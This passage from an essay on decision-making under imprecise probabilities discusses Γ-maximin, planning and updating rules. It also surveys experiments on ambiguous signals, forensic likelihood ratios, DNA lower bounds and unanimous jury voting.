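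In the plan's defence, fair coin tosses would almost never split 1,100 patients so unevenly, so handling such data badly barely worsens the results expected before the data arrive. But that doesn't help someone who already has the data. Less extreme splits are common, and Lim and Park find similar conflicts in an experiment that Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues ran with 500 men in Saudi Arabia. The experimenters told half of the men how many other men supported women working outside the home, then offered to sign up all the men's wives for a job-matching service. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 informed men accepted, compared with 1 of the 16 others. The scores are −8 and −7, so the plan is to withhold the information.

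Lim and Park find 18 subgroups in which the plan withholds the information despite statistically significant evidence that it helps, though 16 of these pass only the lenient 10% threshold. They searched many overlapping subgroups, so chance may explain some of the apparent benefits. Whether or not these benefits are real, the score's dependence on group size is a problem. When fewer than half the people in a group accept, adding more people with the same acceptance rate lowers the group's score.

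In another of their examples, an official has two studies of different populations, each with a standard error of 1. The effect in the target population is within 2 of the true effect in the first population and within 1 of that in the second. The minimax-regret plan uses only the second study. If the first study estimates an effect of 5 and the second estimates −0.05, the plan rejects the policy, even though the first study still suggests an effect of at least 1.04 after subtracting 1.96 standard errors and the maximum difference of 2.

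Lim and Park propose two criteria that avoid such conflicts. The agent gives each possible data set a precise probability and decides which distributions to use if those data arrive. This set of distributions may come from Bayes' rule or be a confidence region. The agent then ranks plans by averaging their worst cases, or their largest regrets, over the possible data. The best plan consists of the choices the agent will want to make once the data arrive, so there is no reason to abandon it.

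This suits a development economist who knows roughly what studies of cash transfers tend to find but has no prior over everything that could produce those findings. It helps the doctor less, because the criterion makes the doctor's choices consistent over time by undervaluing the safest plan, which is to wait whatever the result. Suppose the doctor gives a "yes" a probability of 0.5 and keeps the same posterior ranges. The criterion then values this plan at 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5, although it is worth exactly 5 at every false-positive rate. Planning to give the mild treatment after a "yes" has a value of 4, so the doctor chooses that plan and follows it. But the doctor would get 5 without the test, and so would still give up as much as 1 to avoid it.

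### Following the plan anyway

Resolute choice theorists think the agent should make the best plan and follow it. Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, argues that more evidence is always preferable if you are certain to follow the plan that was best beforehand. For example, if you don't check the weather forecast, you can only plan to take an umbrella or not to. Checking lets you also plan to take it only if rain is forecast, and you can still follow either of the original plans by ignoring the forecast.

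Ye extends this to comparisons between forecasts. A perfect forecast lets you carry an umbrella on exactly the days when it rains, which a forecast that is right 70% of the time does not. A more informative source allows every pattern of behaviour that a less informative one does, and often more, so the best available plan cannot get worse. A resolute doctor would take the test, wait whatever the result, and be no worse off for having taken it.

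Ye also reports Peter Wakker's general explanation of why evidence harms agents who are not resolute. Such an agent prefers one plan to another that differs only in what happens after a particular result, but reverses that preference once the result arrives. Before the test, the doctor prefers waiting whatever the result to a plan that gives the mild treatment after a "yes", but after a "yes" the doctor prefers the mild treatment. This reversal violates the independence principle, and because of it the doctor is worse off with the test.

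Whether the doctor should be resolute depends partly on whose welfare is at stake. Suppose a thousand patients take the test. If f is 0.8, 800 of them test "yes", and following the plan gives an average utility of 5 across all thousand, compared with 3.4 if those 800 get the mild treatment. If f is 0.05, 200 test "yes", and waiting gives those 200 an average of 2, whereas the mild treatment would give them 3 and full treatment 8. The plan suits a health service that is responsible for everyone tested. It is harder to justify to a patient who tests "yes", because that patient gains nothing from the good results of those who test "no".

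### Planning around a later self

Bradley and Steele reject resolute choice in favour of sophisticated choice, in which the agent predicts its later decisions and treats them as facts about the world. For example, Odysseus would most like to hear the sirens and stay on the ship without being tied up, but he knows that he would jump overboard, so he has his crew tie him to the mast.

A sophisticated doctor would refuse the test, or ask a colleague to carry out the plan without reporting the result. If the doctor can make such a binding arrangement without losing anything, the doctor keeps the guarantee of 5. If binding arrangements are impossible, the doctor gives up something to remain ignorant. Looking ahead stops a Γ-maximin agent from refusing both of Elga's bets, but here it leads the agent to avoid evidence even at a loss.

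The comparison with Odysseus is also imperfect. He has good reason to distrust his later self, because the sirens would drive him mad. But the doctor who has seen a "yes" is sane, uses the same decision rule as the earlier doctor, and knows everything the earlier doctor knew and one more thing. If the earlier doctor still has reason to restrain the later one, the problem seems to be the rule or how the doctor updates.

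### Updating to fit the plan

Another group of replies changes the update so that the agent still wants to follow the plan. Grünwald and Halpern point out that a best ex ante plan always amounts to applying Bayes' rule to a single distribution that depends on the agent's utilities. In the doctor's case, that distribution can have any false-positive rate from 0.3 to 0.8, because waiting is a best response to a "yes" at each of these rates.

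The economists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff developed rules for updating sets in this spirit. The agent applies Bayes' rule to only part of the credal set, chosen so that the plan that was best before the evidence remains best. After a "yes", a doctor who had planned to wait would have to drop every false-positive rate below about 0.13, so that waiting could not be worth less than the mild treatment. If the doctor can randomise, they would have to drop every rate below 0.3.

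Here the doctor drops models because keeping them would mean abandoning the plan, whereas an agent using maximum-likelihood updating drops models because they predicted the result badly. If successful treatment were worth 30 instead of 10, the doctor would plan to treat after a "yes" and could keep every false-positive rate. Two doctors with the same information and test result would then disagree about which rates were possible only because they valued a cure differently, which makes it hard to regard such a set of rates as a description of the evidence.

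In Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's theory of infra-Bayesianism, the agent keeps all the models after a "yes". For each model, it records the probability of that result and the expected utility the plan would have contributed if the result had been "no". The agent adds this second figure to the value of each option and then applies Γ-maximin.

| | If f = 0.05 | If f = 0.8 | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
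| Contribution of waiting after "no" | 4.6 | 1.0 | |
| Contribution of waiting after "yes" | 0.4 | 4.0 | 5 |
| Contribution of mild treatment after "yes" | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Contribution of treating after "yes" | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

Each contribution is an expected utility multiplied by the probability of the result. The totals in the last column combine the first row with each of the other rows and equal the lower expectations of the three plans. The doctor therefore waits after a "yes", as planned. The model with f = 0.05 no longer counts heavily against waiting, because under that model a "yes" was improbable and the outcome after a "no" would have been good.

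This update removes the conflict without dropping any models or enlarging the prior, but it makes the doctor's choice depend on what would have happened after a result that did not occur. Suppose the hospital starts requiring the mild treatment for everyone who tests "no". The lower totals are then 2.8 for waiting after a "yes", 3 for the mild treatment and 2.2 for treating, so the doctor now gives a patient who tested "yes" the mild treatment instead of waiting.

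## How people and courts treat evidence of uncertain strength

After a positive test of unknown quality, a doctor might follow Γ-maximin, stick to an earlier plan or ignore the result. Economists have tested which of these approaches people take by giving them signals whose accuracy they know only within limits. Courts face the same uncertainty with forensic evidence, and some laboratories deal with it by reporting only the lower end of the range of possible strengths.

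### An urn that makes evidence strong or weak

Larry Epstein and Yoram Halevy's experiment in *Hard-to-Interpret Signals* uses two urns. The payoff urn holds ten balls, and a fair coin decides whether nine are red and one is black, or the reverse. Subjects choose a colour and win $20 if a ball drawn from the payoff urn matches it. The signal urn has the same contents plus N red and N black balls, where N is either 0 or 45. Subjects see the colour of a ball drawn from the signal urn, but don't know N.

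If N is 0, a red signal has a Bayes factor of 9 (9.5 decibans) in favour of the mostly red urn. If N is 45, the signal urn contains 54 or 46 red balls out of 100, so the Bayes factor is only 54/46, or 0.7 decibans. The table shows the probability of winning a bet on red in each case and how an agent who updates every model would value the bet.

| | After a red signal | After a black signal | Average |
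|---|---|---|---|
| N = 0 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| N = 45 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| Γ-maximin value | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Γ-maximax value | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.64 |

For someone betting on red, the worst case is that a red signal is weak and a black one is strong. Maximum-likelihood updating gives the same values, because each colour of signal has probability 1/2 whatever N is.

The experimenters asked subjects what known chance of winning $20 they would consider as good as the bet, both before the signal and after each colour. They counted a subject as averse to signal ambiguity if the average of the two later answers was below the first. This test works even for the many subjects who valued the original bet at less than 0.5.

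Epstein and Halevy included a control group that saw signals of known strength, from an urn with N = 5, because many people misjudge evidence even when they know its strength. They recruited 154 people and analysed the 129 who gave consistent answers and did not react to signals in the wrong direction. The average of a person's later answers was within 2.5 percentage points of their first answer for 50% of the 60 people in the control group, but for only 32% of the 69 who saw the ambiguous signal. The difference is statistically significant at the 5% level.

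The share of averse subjects rose from 20% to 32% (from 12 people to 22, in groups of different sizes), and the share with the opposite attitude rose from 30% to 36%. Ambiguity therefore made people less Bayesian, but the evidence that it made them more cautious is weaker, because the increase in aversion could be due to chance.

Γ-maximin also fits the individual answers badly. After an unfavourable signal, a Γ-maximin agent would value the bet at 0.18, while someone who considered both values of N equally likely would value it at 0.32. Of the 69 subjects, three answered close to 0.32 and 64 answered higher. After a favourable signal, most answered below 0.68, the value if both values of N are equally likely. Most people therefore treated both good and bad news as weak evidence. A Bayesian who thought N was probably 45 would do the same, so this pattern does not require ambiguity aversion.

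Doubts about the payoff urn complicate the test. Epstein and Halevy prove that under Γ-maximin, ambiguity about the prior alone makes an agent seem to like ambiguous signals. Suppose the prior probability of winning is between 0.4 and 0.6, and a signal is right 75% of the time. The lowest probability becomes 0.67 after a favourable signal and 0.18 after an unfavourable one. These average 0.42, which is higher than the lowest prior of 0.4. This may matter because 45% of subjects valued the original bet below 0.475, although its true probability was 0.5.

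People who valued the original bet correctly were more likely to give answers with the right average. With the ambiguous signal, 16 of the 32 who valued the bet correctly did so, compared with 6 of the other 37. But the control group, which faced no ambiguity, showed the same link (21 of 30 against 9 of 30). The experiment may therefore partly measure difficulty with chances that come in stages.

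### Sources with no track record

In *Learning from Unknown Information Sources*, Liang (2025) compared sources whose accuracy might be high or low with sources of known, medium accuracy. Suppose a hypothesis has a prior probability of 1/2 and a source is right either 50% or 90% of the time. Someone who thinks both accuracies equally likely should treat the source like one that is right 70% of the time. A bet that pays 1 if the hypothesis is true is then worth 0.7 after good news and 0.3 after bad news. A Γ-maximin agent would value the bet at 0.5 and 0.1, reacting less to good news and more to bad news than someone who averages the two accuracies.

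Liang's subjects reacted less to news from sources of uncertain accuracy, especially when the news was good. Γ-maximin correctly predicts the difference between good and bad news, but not the weak reaction to bad news. Liang explains the results with a theory in which people are averse and insensitive to uncertainty about accuracy.

Share prices show a similar pattern. Liang treated analysts with no record of past forecasts as uncertain sources and found that prices reacted less to their earnings forecasts, particularly when the forecasts were good news. The weaker reaction could mean that investors expect newcomers to be less accurate, but that would not explain the difference between good and bad news unless newcomers also tend to be more optimistic.

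Liang's 2020 thesis of the same title also reports that people's reactions to uncertain accuracy did not correlate with how they valued bets with uncertain odds. If so, a person's caution with Ellsberg's urns will not predict how they respond to a medical test of unknown quality. Epstein and Halevy did find a link, but they measured attitudes to ambiguity only indirectly, through a two-stage bet with known odds.

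### Messages that may be false

Dilation offers a sharper test. In *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019) asked Princeton students to value a $20 bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 50 balls of each of two colours. The students then received a message naming the ball's colour. A chip drawn from a bag of unknown composition determined whether the message was true.

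Suppose the probability that the message is true could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. Full updating then widens the probability of winning from exactly 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.8, whatever the message says. A Γ-maximin agent should therefore value the bet less after receiving the message and be willing to pay to avoid it. Maximum-likelihood updating gives the same prediction.

Of the 89 students in the analysis, 35 were ambiguity-averse in a separate comparison of bets. Among these 35, 57% did not change their valuation, 31% lowered it and 11% raised it. After the researchers excluded two outliers, the more averse students did not lower it more than the less averse ones. About half were indifferent to receiving the message, and 37% preferred to avoid it. For most people, these results contradict Γ-maximin combined with either updating rule, though about a third behaved as the combination predicts.

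Ignoring the message would explain the majority's behaviour, as would Tang's conditional maximum likelihood, which keeps the probability at 1/2. Hanany and Klibanoff's approach, in which agents carry out the plan that was best before the message, is another possible explanation. Shishkin and Ortoleva also suggest that people may choose whether to process a message, and decline when it can only make them worse off.

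Of the 17 ambiguity-seeking students, 59% valued the bet more after the message, as Γ-maximax with full updating predicts. But the researchers used the same initial valuation to classify students and to measure their reactions. A student whose initial valuation happened to be too low would look both more ambiguity-seeking and more responsive to the message.

Kellner, Le Quement and Riener (2022), in *Reacting to ambiguous messages*, studied messages that are partly useful. A computer picks a number from 0 to 100, and subjects guess it, losing more the further off their guess is. One message means that the number is below 50. Two others, X and #, refer to the two parts of the upper half, divided at a threshold such as 96. A ball drawn from an urn of unknown composition decides whether X means "50 to 96" and # means "96 to 100", or the reverse.

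If both colours of ball are equally likely, X and # show only that the number is at least 50, so the best guess is 75. But that guess has an expected error of 23 if the number is above 96, and about 11.6 if it is between 50 and 96. A Γ-maximin agent who considers every composition of the urn will guess 83.9, which has an expected error of about 14.1 in both cases. If the threshold is 86, 64 or 54 instead of 96, the agent will guess 80, 70 or 66.1 respectively.

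The main analysis covers the 48% of the experiment's 119 subjects who nearly always gave the exact answer when the probabilities were known. People may guess near a threshold just because they have seen it, so the researchers measured this tendency in tasks where the threshold carried no information. After allowing for it, ambiguity-averse subjects raised their guesses by 0.13 for each one-point increase in the threshold, compared with the 0.35 to 0.42 that Γ-maximin predicts.

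When subjects knew that the urn held equal numbers of each colour, the figure was 0.10. This was not significantly different from zero, but it was also close to 0.13, so the experiment gives little reason to think that ambiguity caused the shift. Even a clear shift would not show that subjects follow Γ-maximin, because an agent who follows Γ-maximax and considers every composition would shift further in the same direction.

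The shift does count against planning, because the best Γ-maximin plan before the message is to guess 75 after either X or #. Kellner and colleagues suggest that people ignore only messages with no overall value. The messages in their experiment always reveal whether the number is above 50, whereas Shishkin and Ortoleva's reveal nothing definite. Kellner and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kops and Pasichnichenko in which people did avoid messages that cause dilation, even though this slightly lowered their payoffs.

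### Good and bad news in markets

Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed in 2008 that ambiguity-averse investors overreact to bad news and underreact to good news. Suppose the value of an asset is normally distributed with mean m and variance 1, and investors see a signal s, which is the value plus random noise of variance v. The revised estimate is

m + (s − m) / (1 + v)

If a buyer knows only that v lies between 0.25 and 4, the weight on the signal is between 0.2 and 0.8. A Γ-maximin buyer lowers the estimate by 0.8 for a signal one unit below m, but raises it by only 0.2 for a signal one unit above.

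In *Information Ambiguity, Market Institutions, and Asset Prices*, Bao, Duffy and Zhu (2025) tested this in three settings. In each, participants learned the variance of the noise in the first 15 periods, but in the last five they knew only that it was between 0.25 and 4. About 67% of participants were ambiguity-averse in a separate test.

The predicted asymmetry was strongest when people just forecast the asset's value. It was weaker in a call market, where all trades happen at one price, and weakest in a double auction, where traders continually make offers to buy and sell. A seller is worse off if the asset turns out to be valuable, so the seller's worst case is the opposite of the buyer's. Bao and colleagues found that buyers' and sellers' opposite biases cancelled out in the double auction. Ambiguity pushed the asset's price below its value only in the forecasting task.

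The market results fit the idea that each option has its own worst case. The forecasting result is harder to explain, because a forecaster who is paid for accuracy gains nothing from a low estimate. Γ-maximin applied to forecasting errors would lead to equal reactions to good and bad news. The asymmetry may therefore reflect general pessimism, or a habit of thinking like a buyer. The ambiguous periods always came last, so the effects of ambiguity could be mixed up with those of experience.

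These experiments don't settle how people should choose. Half of Epstein and Halevy's control group departed from Bayes' rule when they knew exactly how the signal worked, and nobody concludes from this that Bayes' rule is wrong for known probabilities. To learn which rules people endorse, experimenters would have to explain what each rule implies and then let people revise their answers. The experiments are more useful for testing theories that predict behaviour. For example, theories in which a sender gains by sending ambiguous messages often assume that receivers update every probability model, but most of Shishkin and Ortoleva's ambiguity-averse subjects did not behave that way.

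### One Bayes factor or a range in court?

Forensic scientists usually call the Bayes factor a likelihood ratio. In *The Bayes' factor*, Taroni, Garbolino and colleagues (2021) defend it as the best measure of the value of evidence, and illustrate a common mistake with an example from the statistician John Darroch. Any of 10,000 men in a town could have committed a crime, and 200 of them work in a mine. Traces at the scene show that the culprit is a miner, and police find matching traces on one man's clothes. An innocent man has only a 2% chance of carrying such traces. The mistake is to conclude that this man has only a 2% chance of being innocent, when 199 of the 200 miners are innocent. The traces multiply the odds of guilt by about 50, from 1:9,999 to 1:199.

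The scientist reports the factor of 50 and leaves the other evidence and the verdict to the court. But the scientist may have to use a small sample to estimate how common a trace is. Experts disagree about whether to report the resulting uncertainty separately.

In *An argument against presenting interval quantifications as a surrogate for the value of evidence* (2016), Ommen, Saunders and Neumann argued that a range for the strength of evidence has no direct place in a Bayesian decision, because the Bayes factor already averages over any unknown frequency. Suppose a matching feature occurs in either 1 in 100 people or 1 in 10,000, with equal probability. An innocent person then has a 0.505% chance of matching, and the Bayes factor is 198. This is much closer to 100 than to 10,000, so the single figure already accounts for the chance that the feature is common.

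Taroni and other colleagues argued in *Dismissal of the illusion of uncertainty in the assessment of a likelihood ratio* (2016) that if a probability expresses a person's uncertainty, there is no true Bayes factor for the expert to be uncertain about.

Steven Lund and Hari Iyer of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology took the other side in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017). They argued that Bayes' rule requires jurors to use their own Bayes factor and does not require them to adopt an expert's. Another expert might make equally reasonable assumptions and get a very different figure. Lund and Iyer therefore want experts to show how the result changes across a range of models that meet stated standards of plausibility.

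As with the doctor's false-positive rate, the average depends on the probabilities used to calculate it. The figure of 198 comes from giving the two frequencies equal probability. If the rarer frequency had a probability of 0.99, the Bayes factor would be about 5,000. A court that hears only one of these figures cannot tell how much it depends on the chosen probabilities. If the court hears only the range "100 to 10,000", however, it does not know how to weigh the ends. An expert can give both the single figure and the assumptions that would change it most.

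In 2015, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes advised experts to base their evaluations on the likelihood ratio, which they may express in numbers or words. The guidance leaves experts to decide how to convey doubts about the ratio itself.

### Reporting a lower bound for DNA evidence

DNA laboratories often choose a figure that favours the defendant. British laboratories have reported a one in a billion chance that an unrelated person's DNA would fully match, even when the calculated chance was much smaller. Many laboratories that use STRmix, a program for interpreting mixed DNA samples, report a lower limit that they believe the Bayes factor has a 99% probability of exceeding.

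Suppose the best estimate of a Bayes factor is 10,000 and its limits are 1,000 and 100,000. Suppose also that the other evidence gives odds of guilt of 1 to 1,000, and that the court convicts if the probability of guilt is above 0.9.

| Bayes factor used | Odds of guilt | Probability of guilt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.5 | Acquit |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.91 | Convict |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.99 | Convict |

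A court that relies on the lower bound protects innocent defendants whose DNA matches by coincidence, but it risks acquitting guilty ones. If the best estimate is accurate, ten of every eleven defendants with such a match are guilty, and the court acquits all eleven.

A threshold of 0.9 makes sense if convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. With losses of 9 and 1, the worst expected loss is 4.5 for convicting and 0.99 for acquitting, so a court using Γ-minimax would also acquit. If the upper limit on the probability of guilt is close to 1, it would convict when the lower limit is above about 0.89. In criminal trials, a court that uses the lower limit will therefore act almost exactly like one that uses Γ-minimax.

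Using only the lower limit of a probability and applying Γ-minimax can lead to different decisions when the two errors are equally serious, as they might be in a paternity case. Suppose the probability of paternity is between 0.4 and 0.95, and either error has a loss of 1. A court that uses only the lower limit will reject the claim, because 0.4 is below one half. This protects only the party contesting the claim. Γ-minimax accepts the claim, because the worst expected loss is 0.6 for accepting it and 0.95 for rejecting it.

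Reporting the lower limit of a Bayes factor can also harm anyone who becomes a suspect in the defendant's place. If the DNA points away from the defendant's guilt, the Bayes factor is below 1, and reporting its lower limit exaggerates the evidence of innocence. When the only question is which of two people left a stain, the lowest Bayes factor in favour of one corresponds to the highest in favour of the other.

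The understatement in lower bounds also adds up. If experts report three independent pieces of evidence, each 10 decibans below its best estimate, the total is 30 decibans too low, a factor of 1,000. Independent errors would usually partly cancel instead.

A statistical lower bound covers only some of the ways in which evidence can be weak. The STRmix limit, for example, does not account for the chance that a laboratory swapped two samples. If mistakes produce a false match once in 10,000 comparisons, the Bayes factor cannot exceed 10,000, however rare the DNA profile is, and a lower bound of 100 million would be far too high.

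### Juries and evidence of unknown accuracy

Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in 1998 that requiring a unanimous verdict can lead juries to convict more innocent people. In their model, each juror privately receives a signal of guilt or innocence. Suppose there are 12 jurors, the prior probability of guilt is 1/2, and each signal is right 75% of the time. A juror's vote affects the verdict only if the other 11 all vote to convict. If those 11 followed their signals, they all received signals of guilt, so even a juror with a signal of innocence should put the odds of guilt at 3^10, or 59,049, to 1. That juror should vote to convict unless the standard of proof is a probability of guilt above 0.99998. Since every juror can reason this way, jurors in equilibrium sometimes vote to convict despite signals of innocence.

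In *Unanimous Jury Voting with an Ambiguous Likelihood*, Fabrizi, Lippert and colleagues (2019) let jurors' signals have any accuracy within a range and assume that jurors follow Γ-maximin. For a juror with a signal of innocence, the worst case is the lowest accuracy, whichever way that juror votes, because the jury will probably acquit anyway and the risk of freeing a guilty person is greatest when signals are poor.

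Jurors therefore act as if all signals had the lowest possible accuracy, so they learn less from one another's votes. If accuracy could be as low as 55%, the odds in the example fall from 59,049 to about 7.4, a probability of 0.88. A juror with a standard of proof of 0.9 will then follow a signal of innocence. The effect is fragile, because a thirteenth juror raises the odds to 9.1, a probability of 0.90, which just passes the standard. (The working paper gives 0.90 for the example, but that figure is correct for 13 jurors.)

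It also leads jurors to acquit more of the guilty, as using the lower bound for DNA does. Suppose the true accuracy is 75%. If all 12 jurors know this and have a standard of 0.9, in equilibrium they convict about 0.6% of innocent defendants and 23% of guilty ones. If they think accuracy could be as low as 55% and follow their own signals, they convict almost no innocent defendants but only 3% of guilty ones. If a false conviction counts as nine times as bad as a false acquittal, the second jury does worse overall.

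When the prior is ambiguous, by contrast, the chance of convicting an innocent person still does not vanish as the jury grows, as Matthew Ryan finds in *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg*. In *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, Li and Suzuki (2015) find that subjects vote strategically even when given no explicit information about the accuracy of signals.

Fabrizi and colleagues tested their theory with 192 students in New Zealand, who voted in groups of six over 20 rounds. The payments made a false conviction nine times as costly as a false acquittal. The table compares the students' votes with the equilibrium predictions for six jurors.

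| Votes to convict | Accuracy 70% | Accuracy 80% | Accuracy 60–80% | Accuracy 70–90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a signal of innocence: predicted | 15% | 27% | 0% | 15% |
| All subjects | 17% | 24% | 18% | 21% |
| Ambiguity-averse subjects | 27% | 30% | 13% | 13% |
| After a signal of guilt: predicted | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All subjects | 44% | 69% | 58% | 46% |
| Ambiguity-averse subjects | 47% | 75% | 46% | 38% |

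After signals of innocence, votes were close to the predictions when accuracy was known. When accuracy was ambiguous, ambiguity-averse subjects voted to convict less often, as the theory predicts. But they also did so after signals of guilt, where the theory predicts no change. They seem to have become more reluctant to convict in general, rather than more likely to follow their own signals.

Unanimous votes to convict were very rare because so many people voted to acquit despite a signal of guilt. No group convicted an innocent defendant in any of the four conditions, and groups acquitted between 95% and 100% of guilty defendants. Because there were no false convictions, the experiment could not show whether ambiguity makes them less common.
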